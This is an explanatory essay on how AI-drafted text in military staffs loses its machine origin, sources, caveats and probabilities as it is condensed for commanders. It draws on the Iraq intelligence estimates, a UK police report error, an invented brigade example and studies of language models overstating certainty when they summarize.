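# Loss of AI provenance as machine-drafted text moves through military staffs to commanders

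## How staff text reaches a commander, and where language models now write it

Military commanders rely largely on documents written by others to make decisions. Their staffs collect information, work out options and draft papers, and several people handle each paper before the commander sees a short version. Since December 2025, the United States military has told its personnel to use language models, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for this sort of writing. A text's provenance is the record of where it came from, what it is based on and who or what changed it. This record can be lost as a draft moves up to the commander, leaving the final version without its caveats, sources, stated uncertainty or any sign that a machine wrote part of it.

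### The staff chain

A military staff is the group of officers, sergeants and civilians who work for a commander without commanding units of their own. They are divided into sections by field, such as intelligence, operations, logistics or communications. According to the U.S. Army, one of a staff's primary functions is to help the commander make timely and accurate decisions. An older Army manual, *FM 101-5* (1997), lists duties common to all sections, including advising the commander and keeping estimates of the situation up to date.

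An action officer usually writes the first draft of a staff product. The section chief edits that draft and sends it on as the section's view. A planning officer then merges the work of all the sections into one plan or briefing, cutting overlaps and making the terms consistent. The chief of staff, who runs the staff on the commander's behalf, reviews the merged version and decides whether it is ready. By the time the commander reads a paragraph, four people may have worked on it, and the later ones often haven't seen the material it was based on.

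For a major operation, this happens several times. The Department of the Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) lists seven steps in the formal planning method. The staff receives the mission, analyzes it, develops courses of action (the candidate plans), war-games them, compares them, gets the commander's approval for one, and produces the order. Text from the early steps feeds the later ones, so a sentence in the mission analysis can reappear, reworded, in the final order.

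Headquarters keep a record of who handled a paper. The Department of the Army's *Staff Action Process and Correspondence Policies* (2003), written for the Army's top headquarters in Washington, required an action officer to list the name, position and office of everyone who coordinated on a paper. Nobody could treat an office's silence as agreement, and an office that disagreed had to file a formal statement. Comments had to give official positions and leave out personal opinions, so an action officer's private doubt was left out unless the office adopted it. Under the rules, "Office of the G-4" meant that someone in the logistics office had looked at the paper, while "The G-4" meant that its chief had personally read it. These rules predate language models by about two decades, and they track people and their agreement.

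The same rules required a reply to the President within 24 hours and a reply to a member of Congress within four working days. A tool that drafts in seconds would appeal to people working to such short deadlines.

### Four products, each shorter on evidence than the last

The running estimate is a staff section's continuously updated assessment of the situation in its own field. It is the closest of the four products to the evidence. The section uses it to judge whether the current operation is going as the commander intended and whether the section can support what comes next. Under Army doctrine, it covers facts, assumptions, the state of friendly forces, enemy activity, civil considerations, and conclusions and recommendations with their risks.

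People who train staffs are still debating how much of the staff's work a commander should see. Three Army majors and a civilian analyst who coach division headquarters address this in *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 2* (2025), a paper for the Army's lessons-learned center that Small Wars Journal republished. They had watched commanders leave meetings without the knowledge they needed because staffs showed them raw numbers, such as a combat power percentage, without analysis. They recommend putting conclusions first. If the facts are two, four and three, the staff should brief the sum, nine. Staff members must be able to show their work when asked, but "they should not brief the homework by default."

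This is sensible advice for a commander with little time, and it isn't about AI. But it assumes that the homework exists and that the officer giving the briefing knows it well enough to defend it. An officer who got the nine from a language model may not have a two, four and three to show.

An annex is an attachment to a plan or order that gives the detailed contribution of one staff section, such as intelligence, engineers or fire support. An annex isn't always shorter than the estimate it draws on, but it includes less of the reasoning. A judgment that was supported with argument in the estimate appears in the annex as a task or a planning figure.

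The executive summary is a short text at the front of a packet. On the Department of the Army's *Army Staffing Form* (2011), it consists of a purpose, a discussion and a recommendation, and the full papers are attached behind it as lettered tabs. The same page has boxes for "approved" and "disapproved", so a senior official can decide without opening a tab.

The last step is the decision briefing, a short presentation in which staff ask a commander to choose among options. An Army lesson plan, *Decision Brief* (1996), defines it as essentially a staff study in oral form, meant to obtain a decision. A full briefing still has room to discuss doubts. The checklist in PM e-Tool Kit's *Decision Briefing*, a guide for defense program managers, has eleven elements, including assumptions, the analysis of each alternative and the key risks of the recommended plan, though each element gets only a slide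 or part of one. Presenters should also expect challenges to their assumptions and methods.

Lengths vary a great deal between headquarters, but staff might condense a fifteen-page running estimate into one paragraph of an executive summary, and then into two lines on a briefing slide. At about forty lines to a page, the slide text is roughly 1/300 the length of the estimate, and most of what they cut is the support for the conclusion.

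### What a language model produces

Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. Further training steers it toward answers that people rate as helpful. To write a reply, the model takes in the user's request, computes a probability for every possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It can do this without looking up a document. Training blends the influence of millions of documents into the same weights, so a finished sentence carries no record of which ones shaped it. The probabilities measure how well a word fits the text so far, not how likely a claim is to be true, and ordinary chat windows don't display them. Vincent (2026) calls the resulting text "convincing but not always correct" in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's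 enterprise genAI portal*.

Software built around the model can help with sources. The military's platform accepts uploaded files, retrieves passages from them and can draw on the web, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). The software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question, so that the answer can cite them. This helps the user, who can open the file and check. But the citation may point to the wrong passage, and an editor can delete it. Similarly, a model generates a word like "probably" because it fits the text, and the word may or may not reflect the strength of the evidence.

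### GenAI.mil

The Defense Department opened the platform, GenAI.mil, on December 9, 2025. (The department has also been called the Department of War since President Trump signed an executive order in September 2025. Vincent points out that officially changing the name would take an act of Congress.) GenAI.mil began with one product, Google's Gemini for Government, on the unclassified network. The department authorized it for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret.

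Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the AI platform in a memorandum to all personnel. According to Arroyo (2025), in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*, staff were to log in, learn the platform and build it into their daily work immediately. Lopez (2025), in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*, quotes the instruction: "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day." A battle rhythm is a headquarters' regular cycle of meetings, reports and briefings, so on a plain reading the instruction covers the products described above. Hegseth listed writing documents first among the tool's uses. Users see a reminder to double-check the tool's output. Separate rules govern whether a document drafted this way needs a label saying so.

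Adoption was fast, though the counts don't fit together well. Officials said about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI before GenAI.mil launched. Two months after the launch, the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported over one million unique users, and by then DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* had reported that nearly every service had made the platform its main AI system. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). That was almost certainly too high, because in May the department had counted 1.3 million users and a little over 57 million prompts since launch. That is about 44 prompts per user in five and a half months, or roughly two a week, although many users had joined late.

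James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, gave a more careful figure in September. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) quotes him as saying that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform and that about half a million did so "pretty much every day". Within two days, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported another official's claim of more users in a single week than Mazol had counted in total. Mazol may have been using an old number, since *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had reported nearly the same total at the start of July. The half million near-daily users matter more than either total for the question of who drafts staff papers.

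On August 31, 2026, the Department of War began offering OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok models alongside Gemini. The military version of ChatGPT is meant for document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Anthropic's Claude was on the original list, but the company and the Pentagon clashed over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Claude was never added. By the department's count, personnel have also built hundreds of thousands of agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with less supervision than a chat needs.

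### Documented uses and inferred ones

User counts show that people log in, but not what happens to the text afterwards. Few public accounts describe named units drafting with these tools.

The most detailed account concerns the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, which writes Army manuals. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) describes writers using AI tools to search hundreds of texts for historical examples, fix grammar and start a draft. In one case, Lt. Col. Scott McMahan's team gave a tool some initial thoughts, received three paragraphs and kept one sentence, which McMahan called powerful and useful. A reader of the resulting text could not tell from the wording which sentence the tool wrote.

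McMahan also said that the models invent facts and confuse their sources. One AI-generated question for a doctrine test relied on an outdated manual, and the test writer caught the error only because they were an expert on the topic. Stenson writes for an Army public affairs office, which has reason to present the tools favorably, so I would give these admissions more weight than the praise around them. The directorate's answer is that humans will review every line. That is demanding even for an office full of subject specialists, and a chief of staff merging the work of eight sections lacks that expertise.

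A second documented use is drafting reports to Congress. Pentagon officials described this openly in June 2026 (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). These reports go to legislators rather than commanders, but they take a similar route, from a drafter through reviewers to a senior signatory.

There is less evidence from units closer to the field. Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*, reports that a Pentagon team has placed technical experts in operational units and is streamlining workflows for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. Both have large staffs that constantly produce estimates, annexes and briefings, but "streamlining workflows" could mean drafting those products or something else, such as sorting supply requests.

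The use of models for running estimates, annexes and decision briefings in field headquarters is therefore an inference. It seems fairly safe, because personnel are under orders to use the tools daily, half a million people use them more or less daily, and staff work is largely writing. But none of these accounts follows a paragraph from a model through a section chief to a commander's decision. The inference is also weaker for war plans than for policy and administrative papers, because plans against a real enemy are mostly classified and the models now on GenAI.mil run on the unclassified network. Mazol said in September that the department intends to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks as well.

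## The four kinds of information a reader can lose

Whichever network a staff officer uses to draft a paper, the commander who reads it can lose four kinds of information about it: its machine origin, its sources, its uncertainty and its review history. People often confuse these, for example by asking whether a paragraph is "AI or verified" when it could be both or neither.

Machine origin is the fact that a language model wrote some or all of the text. A fuller record would also identify the model and the passages it wrote.

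A source is whatever a claim is based on, such as a patrol report, a satellite image or a table in a manual. (Intelligence rules give the word a separate legal meaning.) A reader who knows what the source is can examine it, even if it is poor.

The National Academies' *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) defines uncertainty as a lack of precise knowledge about the truth, whether or not anyone can quantify it. A staff paper expresses uncertainty through estimates of probability, such as "likely", and through caveats that state the assumptions behind a claim and the gaps in the evidence.

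Review history is the record of who checked which claims, what they checked them against, and what they objected to. A signature records little of this. It shows that somebody approved the paper, but the signer may not have opened a single source.

### Cases where one kind goes missing

One of the best-documented losses of uncertainty long predates language models. On October 1, 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a classified joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. Three days later, the Director of Central Intelligence published an unclassified white paper with a nearly identical summary. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the two summaries. The classified one read "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW [biological warfare] agents". The public one left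 out "We judge that", which turned a judgment into a statement of fact.

The officer in charge of the white paper told the committee's staff that he had asked for the change purely for style, because the paper might go out without a named author and then "we" wouldn't refer to anyone. He also thought the heading "key judgments" showed that everything below it was an assessment. But a 1998 white paper had used "we" only once and still kept phrases like "the evidence strongly suggests" and "Iraq probably". The 2002 drafters could have done the same, but their caveat was attached to "we", so they lost it when they cut the pronoun.

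Elsewhere in the same summary, an estimate kept its "probably" but lost the caveat that explained it. The classified version stated that there was "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile, then put it at probably 100 to 500 metric tons. The public version had "probably" and "a few hundred metric tons", without the caveat. Its readers could see that the figure was uncertain, but not how little evidence supported it.

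The committee found that the classified estimate was itself overstated, so restoring every caveat would not have made the white paper accurate. The estimate's summary stated without qualification that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons", though a CIA analyst told the committee's staff that the later text was more careful. Another analyst pointed out that many readers never get past the summary.

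Readers can also miss a caveat that stays in the document. The State Department's intelligence bureau had written that claims about Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious". While formatting the estimate, staff moved the discussion of aluminum tubes into an annex and accidentally moved the uranium dissent with it. The dissent ended up about 60 pages from the passage it disputed. The bureau's analysts didn't notice when they edited their text again before publication.

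The same uranium claim later lost its review history, although it carried a source. In early October 2002 the CIA asked the White House to remove it from President Bush's upcoming Cincinnati speech, first in a memo and then in a phone call from the CIA's director to Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser. The White House removed the sentence, and the CIA sent another memo explaining that the evidence was weak. Less than four months later, the claim reappeared in drafts of the State of the Union address. The White House's *Press Briefing by Dan Bartlett and Steve Hadley* (2003) recounts that those drafts contained sentences beginning "we know", and that officials asked the speechwriters to give a source for each to make the speech more credible. The uranium sentence now began "The British government has learned", but nobody reviewing it connected it with the CIA's objections,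 which had included doubts about the British reporting. Hadley told reporters that he "should have recalled" the controversy.

A full review history would have been less clear-cut than that account suggests. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that on the day of the Cincinnati speech, the CIA had proposed the wording "Sought uranium from Africa" for a different White House paper. In January, nobody in the intelligence agencies asked for the sentence to be removed. Hadley would have seen an unresolved disagreement in the record, which is still a good reason to stop and call someone to check.

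A label can disclose that a machine made a product without giving the product's sources. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, labels products that no human has touched "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the label includes a matrix showing which steps a machine carried out, such as analyzing the image or sending out the result. The agency's director, Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, said this lets commanders weigh the product and perhaps ask more questions. The label is more informative than a generic stamp, but everything he described concerns machine origin. The agency didn't release the full wording, so it may include more. A staff paper could easily carry a similar label and cite nothing. If it said "Prepared with AI assistance. The bridge will support 70-ton vehicles,"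 the reader would know that a machine helped but not whether anyone had measured the bridge.

A reader can lose a text's machine origin without losing any other information about it. If the doctrine writers at Fort Leavenworth check their one machine-written sentence against a manual, the sentence has a source and a review history, and only its origin is hidden from the reader. It's hard to see how this harms the reader.

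A police case from Birmingham, England, shows the harm more clearly. In October 2025 West Midlands Police sent a written report to a safety advisory group, a local body that advises on public events. The group had already advised barring fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match, and it meant to use the report to reconsider that advice. The report cited a 2023 match against West Ham that never took place. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) informed the government that the chief constable had told inspectors the force had not used AI, but that another interviewee had told them the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI tool. The most senior level of the force had approved the report, but the force's intelligence lead took no part in preparing it, and some of the material never passed through the force's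 intelligence structure.

So machine origin, a usable source and proper checking were all missing, but a senior approval remained. The force's chief had also lost track of the origin. The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026) reports that he told members of Parliament the mistake came from "one individual doing one Google search" before he corrected himself. He has since left the post, and the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), is investigating his conduct and that of three officers and a staff member.

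### An invented example: the 14th Brigade

The following example is invented. A division staff is on a training exercise, so it can use an unclassified AI tool. An action officer in the intelligence section uploads two exercise reports and asks a model how soon an enemy brigade could attack. The officer puts the answer into the section's running estimate:

"The 14th Brigade is likely (about 65 percent) to be ready to attack within 72 hours if the fuel convoy sighted on May 3 reached it. No report since April 20 covers the condition of its tanks."

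Underneath, the officer adds a note: "AI draft based on reports 12 and 17. Sgt. Ortiz checked the convoy sighting against report 12. Nobody has checked the rest."

This is decent staff writing. It has a probability and two caveats: an assumption about fuel and a gap in the reporting on tanks. The note covers machine origin, sources and review history. Four people then handle it.

The section chief writes the intelligence annex: "Assuming it has received fuel (report 12), the 14th Brigade is likely to be ready to attack within 72 hours." The chief moves the missing tank reports to a list of intelligence gaps at the back, where they seem to belong, and drops the note because the annex format has no place for it.

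A planning officer writes in the executive summary: "Now refueled, the 14th Brigade is likely to be ready to attack within 72 hours." Trying to save words, the officer has taken "assuming it has received fuel" to mean that the brigade has received fuel.

Another officer makes the slide: "14th Bde refueled, ready to attack in 72 hrs."

The briefer, who has seen only the slide, tells the commander: "Ma'am, expect the 14th Brigade to hit us in three days."

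| Version | Machine origin | Sources | Probability | Fuel assumption | Gap on tanks | Review history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running estimate | Stated | Two reports | "Likely", about 65% | Stated | Stated | One claim checked, rest unchecked |
| Annex paragraph | Gone | One report | "Likely" | Stated | Moved to a list at the back | Gone |
| Summary sentence | Gone | Gone | "Likely" | Now a fact | Gone | Gone |
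| Slide bullet | Gone | Gone | Gone | Now a fact | Gone | Gone |
| Spoken line | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |

Two of these changes do more damage than simple deletion. The briefer turned a statement about what the brigade could do into a prediction of what it would do, which no report supported. The planning officer's "now refueled" made the unchanged word "likely" false, because the 65 percent held only if the fuel had arrived. Suppose the chance of that was 70 percent and the brigade can't attack without fuel. Then the chance that it will be ready is 0.65 × 0.7, or about 46 percent, which is slightly worse than even. An editor who removes an assumption has to lower the probability to compensate, which requires knowing how likely the assumption was to be true.

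### How often a caveat arrives

A long enough chain of editors will lose many caveats, even if each editor is careful. Suppose each of four editors keeps a given caveat with probability 0.8. The chance that it reaches the commander is 0.8^4, or about 0.41. If the brigade's two caveats survive independently, the chance that both arrive is about 0.17. For a single caveat to have a 90 percent chance of getting through all four editors, each would have to keep it about 97 percent of the time.

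The 0.8 is only an illustration, though researchers have run experiments on how much summaries leave out. The calculation also assumes independence, meaning that an editor who receives the caveat is equally likely to keep it whatever the earlier editors did and whatever the caveat is about. This assumption will often be false in a real headquarters.

Editors tend to agree about which caveats matter. Suppose half of all caveats look vital to everyone, and each editor keeps them 95 percent of the time, while the other half look minor, and each editor keeps them 65 percent of the time. The first desk still keeps 80 percent on average, but about 81 percent of the vital-looking caveats reach the commander, and only 18 percent of the minor-looking ones. Overall, about half get through, compared with 41 percent if every caveat had the same 80 percent chance at each desk. That is good news if the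 staff are right about which caveats are minor, but in the invented example the tank gap looked minor enough to go on a list at the back.

A standing order can influence all the editors' choices at once. If the commander insists on hearing every assumption about enemy fuel, all four editors will probably keep the fuel assumption, and its chance of survival will be close to 1. A slide template with room for only six words per bullet can instead bring one editor's chance of keeping any caveat close to zero, and the caveat will then probably be lost however careful the other editors are.

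The formula also assumes that a lost caveat is never restored, but a briefer who rereads the running estimate the night before can put it back. And it counts each caveat as either kept or dropped, so it cannot represent "now refueled", where an editor kept the words about fuel but reversed their meaning.

### Uncertainty absorption

Organizations were losing doubt in this way long before anyone used slides. March and Simon (1993) call the process uncertainty absorption in *Organizations*, a study of organizational behavior first published in 1958. Someone draws inferences from a body of evidence and passes on the inferences instead of the evidence. Recipients can't easily check the reasoning, so they have to rely on how much they trust the sender. This gives the sender a lot of influence over what everyone further up will treat as fact.

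Staffs couldn't function without uncertainty absorption, because a commander who had to read every patrol report would have no time to make decisions. Army trainers are in effect asking for it when they want staffs to brief their conclusions and leave out the work behind them. It works well when the person who absorbed the uncertainty still knows what it was and can explain it when asked.

The danger grows when analysts base new assessments on earlier conclusions, a practice the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence calls layering. In the committee's example from the Iraq estimate, analysts assessed that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and had stockpiled as much as 500 metric tons of chemical agent. They relied largely on an earlier assessment that Iraq may have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. That assessment relied largely on a still earlier one that the presence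 of a particular tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. Each assessment might have been reasonable with its uncertainty stated. But the estimate didn't make the chain clear, so readers couldn't have known how much the chemical weapons assessment depended on the truck.

The committee accepted that building on earlier judgments is legitimate and often useful, as long as analysts carry the accumulated uncertainty forward, but it objected that the analysts had not done so. The same condition applies to a planning officer who summarizes an annex that a section chief based on a running estimate.

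A language model changes the first step in this chain. In March and Simon's account, the person who first draws a conclusion from the evidence has seen that evidence, but an officer who pastes in a model's paragraph may not have. In that case, the conclusion reaches the staff with its uncertainty already removed, and nobody there knows what the doubts were.

### Is this any different from an anonymous captain?

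One objection is that commanders have always read anonymous drafts. A captain's paragraph goes up as the intelligence section's view, without the captain's name. Captains guess, copy from last year's annex and misread reports. If commanders accepted that, it isn't obvious why they need to know that a machine wrote the first version.

Much of this is right. People made every cut in the white paper, and an AI label would not have prevented them. Similarly, Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the police report and linked only one, the invented match, to AI. The others included a claim that Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers when Maccabi Tel Aviv played in Amsterdam, more than four times the true number.

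But the captain is anonymous only to the commander. The section chief knows who wrote the draft and can ask where a number came from. Inspectors did much the same with the figure of 5,000 officers. Dutch commanders told them that they had deployed 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 to the British force as the number deployed in Paris for a different match. So the inspectors could see how the mistake probably arose. When they asked about the West Ham match, they could trace it only to a search tool. Somebody remembered using Copilot, so the inspectors could learn that the claim came from a machine, but no person had ever had a reason to believe in the match.

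An officer can ask the model, but its new answer may be a plausible justification composed afterward and may not describe how it produced the first one. A captain can also make up a justification, but one who has read the reports can remember what was in them.

The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the source of human-written text can be lost too. The police officer who met the Dutch commanders by video took notes by hand, turned them into an email and threw the notes away. Nobody had recorded the meeting, and inspectors couldn't establish exactly what the Dutch had said. Senate staff asked all the analysts who had coordinated the nuclear part of the Iraq estimate whose idea it was to add the uranium claim to its summary. None of them could remember, though less than two years had passed. Officers also change jobs often, so the captain who wrote last year's annex may be on another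 continent.

In some setups, machine-drafted text is easier to trace than an officer's. If the tool worked from uploaded reports and the headquarters kept the reports, the request and the reply, a reviewer can compare them line by line, which isn't possible when a captain wrote from memory. And if an officer has checked every claim against its source, readers can question that officer, and it matters very little whether a person or a machine drafted the text.

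The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks commanders need to know who wrote every paragraph, but it doesn't cover the case where an officer passed on a model's text without checking it and kept no record. If a staff fails to record the sources of a human draft, it still has a fair chance of recovering them by asking around. That chance is much smaller with unchecked machine text, so the staff has to record the sources at the time.

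Eight captains in eight sections will mostly make different mistakes, so when their drafts agree, a planning officer has some reason to believe them. But if all eight used the same model, their drafts may agree because the model repeated the same mistake. A planning officer who sees no sign that a model wrote the drafts would take their agreement for corroboration.

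## How caveats and probabilities disappear when text is shortened

In the invented brigade example, four rewrites removed a probability and two caveats. Experiments with people and with language models suggest that such losses are fairly typical, although none involved staff officers or real military papers.

### People retelling a risk

In a diffusion chain, one person passes information to a second, who passes it to a third, and so on. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, set up 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read media articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent. Everyone else learned about it by talking with the person before them. The researchers identified 61 pieces of information in the conversations and tracked how each one was passed along.

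In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Only 13 got past the next handoff, and three reached the end, all distorted. Across the chains, people lost the most in the first two handoffs. After that, each piece had about a 0.8 chance of surviving each handoff, which happens to match the figure assumed for staff editors above. Staff officers should do better, because they have the previous version in front of them, while the people in the experiment had only a conversation to go on.

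The sense of danger lasted longer than the facts. Positive statements about triclosan faded faster than negative ones, and listeners' views moved toward the tone of what they had heard. A commander at the end of such a chain could have a strong impression of a threat and little of the evidence for it. Stress does not necessarily make this worse. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020) gave 146 people articles about triclosan and asked them to inform someone else. Concern rose less among those the researchers had put under stress beforehand.

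Skilled writers who work from the full original can avoid much of the loss. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for other doctors. They found no significant difference in how often the articles and the summaries stated broad conclusions.

### Models summarizing and rewriting

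Language models did worse. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a summary's conclusion as broader than the original if the model left out limits on whom the result applied to, changed the result from past to present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. In one case, researchers reported that a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people on particular treatments. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug an effective and safe option for young people with the disease.

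Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained broad conclusions of this kind. When simply asked for summaries, ChatGPT-4o produced 65 with such conclusions, LLaMA 3.3 89 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 40. The difference between the Claude models' summaries and the originals wasn't statistically significant. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Some of these changes are harmless, because summaries often use the present tense, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the evidence supported the broader claims.

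Developers have since replaced all ten models. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that the newer ChatGPT-5 still preferred unqualified generalizations for reporting science, while the people surveyed disliked them.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain, without being told which was which. Its judgments matched the consensus of 129 human raters better than the average rater's did, but the raters agreed only loosely with one another. Five small or medium-sized models changed the certainty in 30 to 49 percent of their rewrites on average, and most of the models raised it more often than they lowered it.

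Bigger models weren't reliably better at preserving certainty. Three models, all of which now have successors, often changed the certainty of scientific findings when asked to rewrite them as news: GPT-5.4 did so 46 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 56 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash about 70 percent. People writing news stories about the same kind of findings changed it 24 percent of the time, but they had other material and other goals, so the comparison is rough. When the three models only had to paraphrase radiology sentences, they changed the certainty between 19 and 27 percent of the time.

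The test closest to staff work comes from hospitals, where clinicians write handoff summaries for whoever takes over a patient. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) marked 9,184 phrases in 1,200 clinical documents, such as "possible pneumonia", with one of five levels of certainty, then had three models write handoff summaries from the documents. Given a plain request, the models kept about half of the findings and preserved the original level of certainty in less than half of those, so only about 24 percent of all the findings appeared in the summaries with their certainty unchanged. About two in five of the findings the models kept had become definite statements, which is more worrying than the omissions because a summary is supposed to leave things out. The models (GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) were small or already dated.

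Belem and colleagues gave models whole radiology reports and found a far lower rate, with the certainty changing in 2 to 5 percent of sentences. Much of the gap probably comes from what each team counted. Belem and colleagues counted every sentence they could match, including plain sentences with no hedge to lose. Du and colleagues counted only the marked phrases, but over a third of those were firm denials such as "no evidence of", and the software that picked out the phrases was right about 82 percent of the time. The rate for hedged sentences in a staff paper could plausibly fall anywhere between the two results.

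An officer can't fix this by telling the model to be accurate. When Peters and Chin-Yee instructed models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion roughly doubled. Instructions that mention certainty work better. Du and colleagues told models to preserve hedged statements, and the models then kept the right level of certainty for 56 to 63 percent of the findings they retained. Belem and colleagues combined a similar instruction with two others, which cut the share of scientific paraphrases that changed the original's certainty from 51 to 40 percent. Increases in certainty also became about as common as decreases, so the bias toward certainty largely disappeared.

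Lowering a model's temperature, which makes its word choice less random, isn't a dependable fix either. It made broad conclusions less common in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests but made changes in certainty more common in tests by Belem and colleagues.

Hedging may also be declining in published writing. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words in the abstracts of machine-learning papers fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, or about 23 percent, after language models came into wide use. This is only a correlation, and the style of abstracts may have changed for other reasons.

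### Summaries of summaries

In the brigade example, each officer worked from the previous version. Belem and colleagues simulated this kind of chain by having models paraphrase their own output five times. With radiology sentences, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty in 20 percent of cases after one paraphrase and in 40 percent after five. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first paraphrase.

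If each rewrite had independently raised the certainty of 20 percent of the sentences not yet changed, five rewrites would have affected 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent, of them. The actual figure of 40 percent suggests that some hedges are much more likely to survive than others, as happens when all the editors on a staff agree about which caveats matter. It also means that the hedges least likely to survive disappear in the early rewrites.

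*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) separated the loss caused by writing briefly from the loss caused by repeatedly summarizing summaries. Six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the most recent model in any of these experiments, played 56 small text games whose rules they had to work out. In one arrangement, a single model played eight rounds and remembered everything. In another, eight copies of a model played one round each, and each copy left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. After eight rounds, the chain of copies had learned about as much as the single player had after four.

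Liu then let each note's writer read the full record of all earlier rounds, within the same 300-character limit. In the games with the largest losses, this recovered 70 to 82 percent of what the chain had lost. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes contained 47 percent of the facts about a game, up from 24 percent. Telling the writer to record evidence, or to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, changed little.

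These notes contained rules that a model had discovered, which aren't the same as caveats in a finished paper. The result is still encouraging for staffs, because it suggests that most of the damage comes from working from a summary instead of the original, and less from the length limit. An officer who makes the slide from the running estimate, using the executive summary as a guide to what matters, should lose less than one who has only the summary.

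Checking only the finished text catches few of the errors introduced earlier. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes a chain of models that act as researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer on financial reports. If the researcher makes up a cost figure, the analyst may calculate a growth rate from it, and the reviewer receives only the growth rate. A check at the final stage reduced the survival rate of false claims from 60.7 to 58.4 percent. A chief of staff who reads only the finished slide has similar difficulty noticing that a caveat is missing.

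### When the original "likely" is unreliable

Keeping the word "likely" helps a commander only if the word meant something definite in the first draft. US intelligence agencies have tried to ensure this with a fixed scale. It appears in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually called ICD 203. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies.) An analyst who expresses a probability in words must use these terms:

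| Term | Alternative | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, the brigade's original 65 percent is "likely", but the 46 percent without the fuel assumption is a "roughly even chance".

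The directive separates likelihood from confidence, which describes how good the basis for a judgment is. For example, an analyst can have high confidence that a coin has an even chance of landing heads. To avoid confusion, the directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so an editor with room for only one sentence has to drop one of them.

Without a fixed scale, readers interpret these words very differently. In the early 1950s Sherman Kent, a senior CIA estimator, asked colleagues what odds they had meant when they agreed to call a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) reviews later research, including a synthesis of 20 studies that found broad agreement on most probability words. The exception was "possible",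 which some people put near zero and others near 50 percent. The ICD 203 scale omits that word.

Petridis and colleagues also asked 19 models to assign probabilities to eleven such words. The models ranked the words in the same order as people do and gave broadly similar values, although they put "possible" at about 51 percent on average, compared with 37 percent for people. So current models can probably interpret a probability word about as well as a staff officer can. Standard terms may be more likely than casual ones to remain when text is shortened. According to *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), compressing transcripts of Japanese health videos mainly removed conversational hedges and left the formal ones more prominent.

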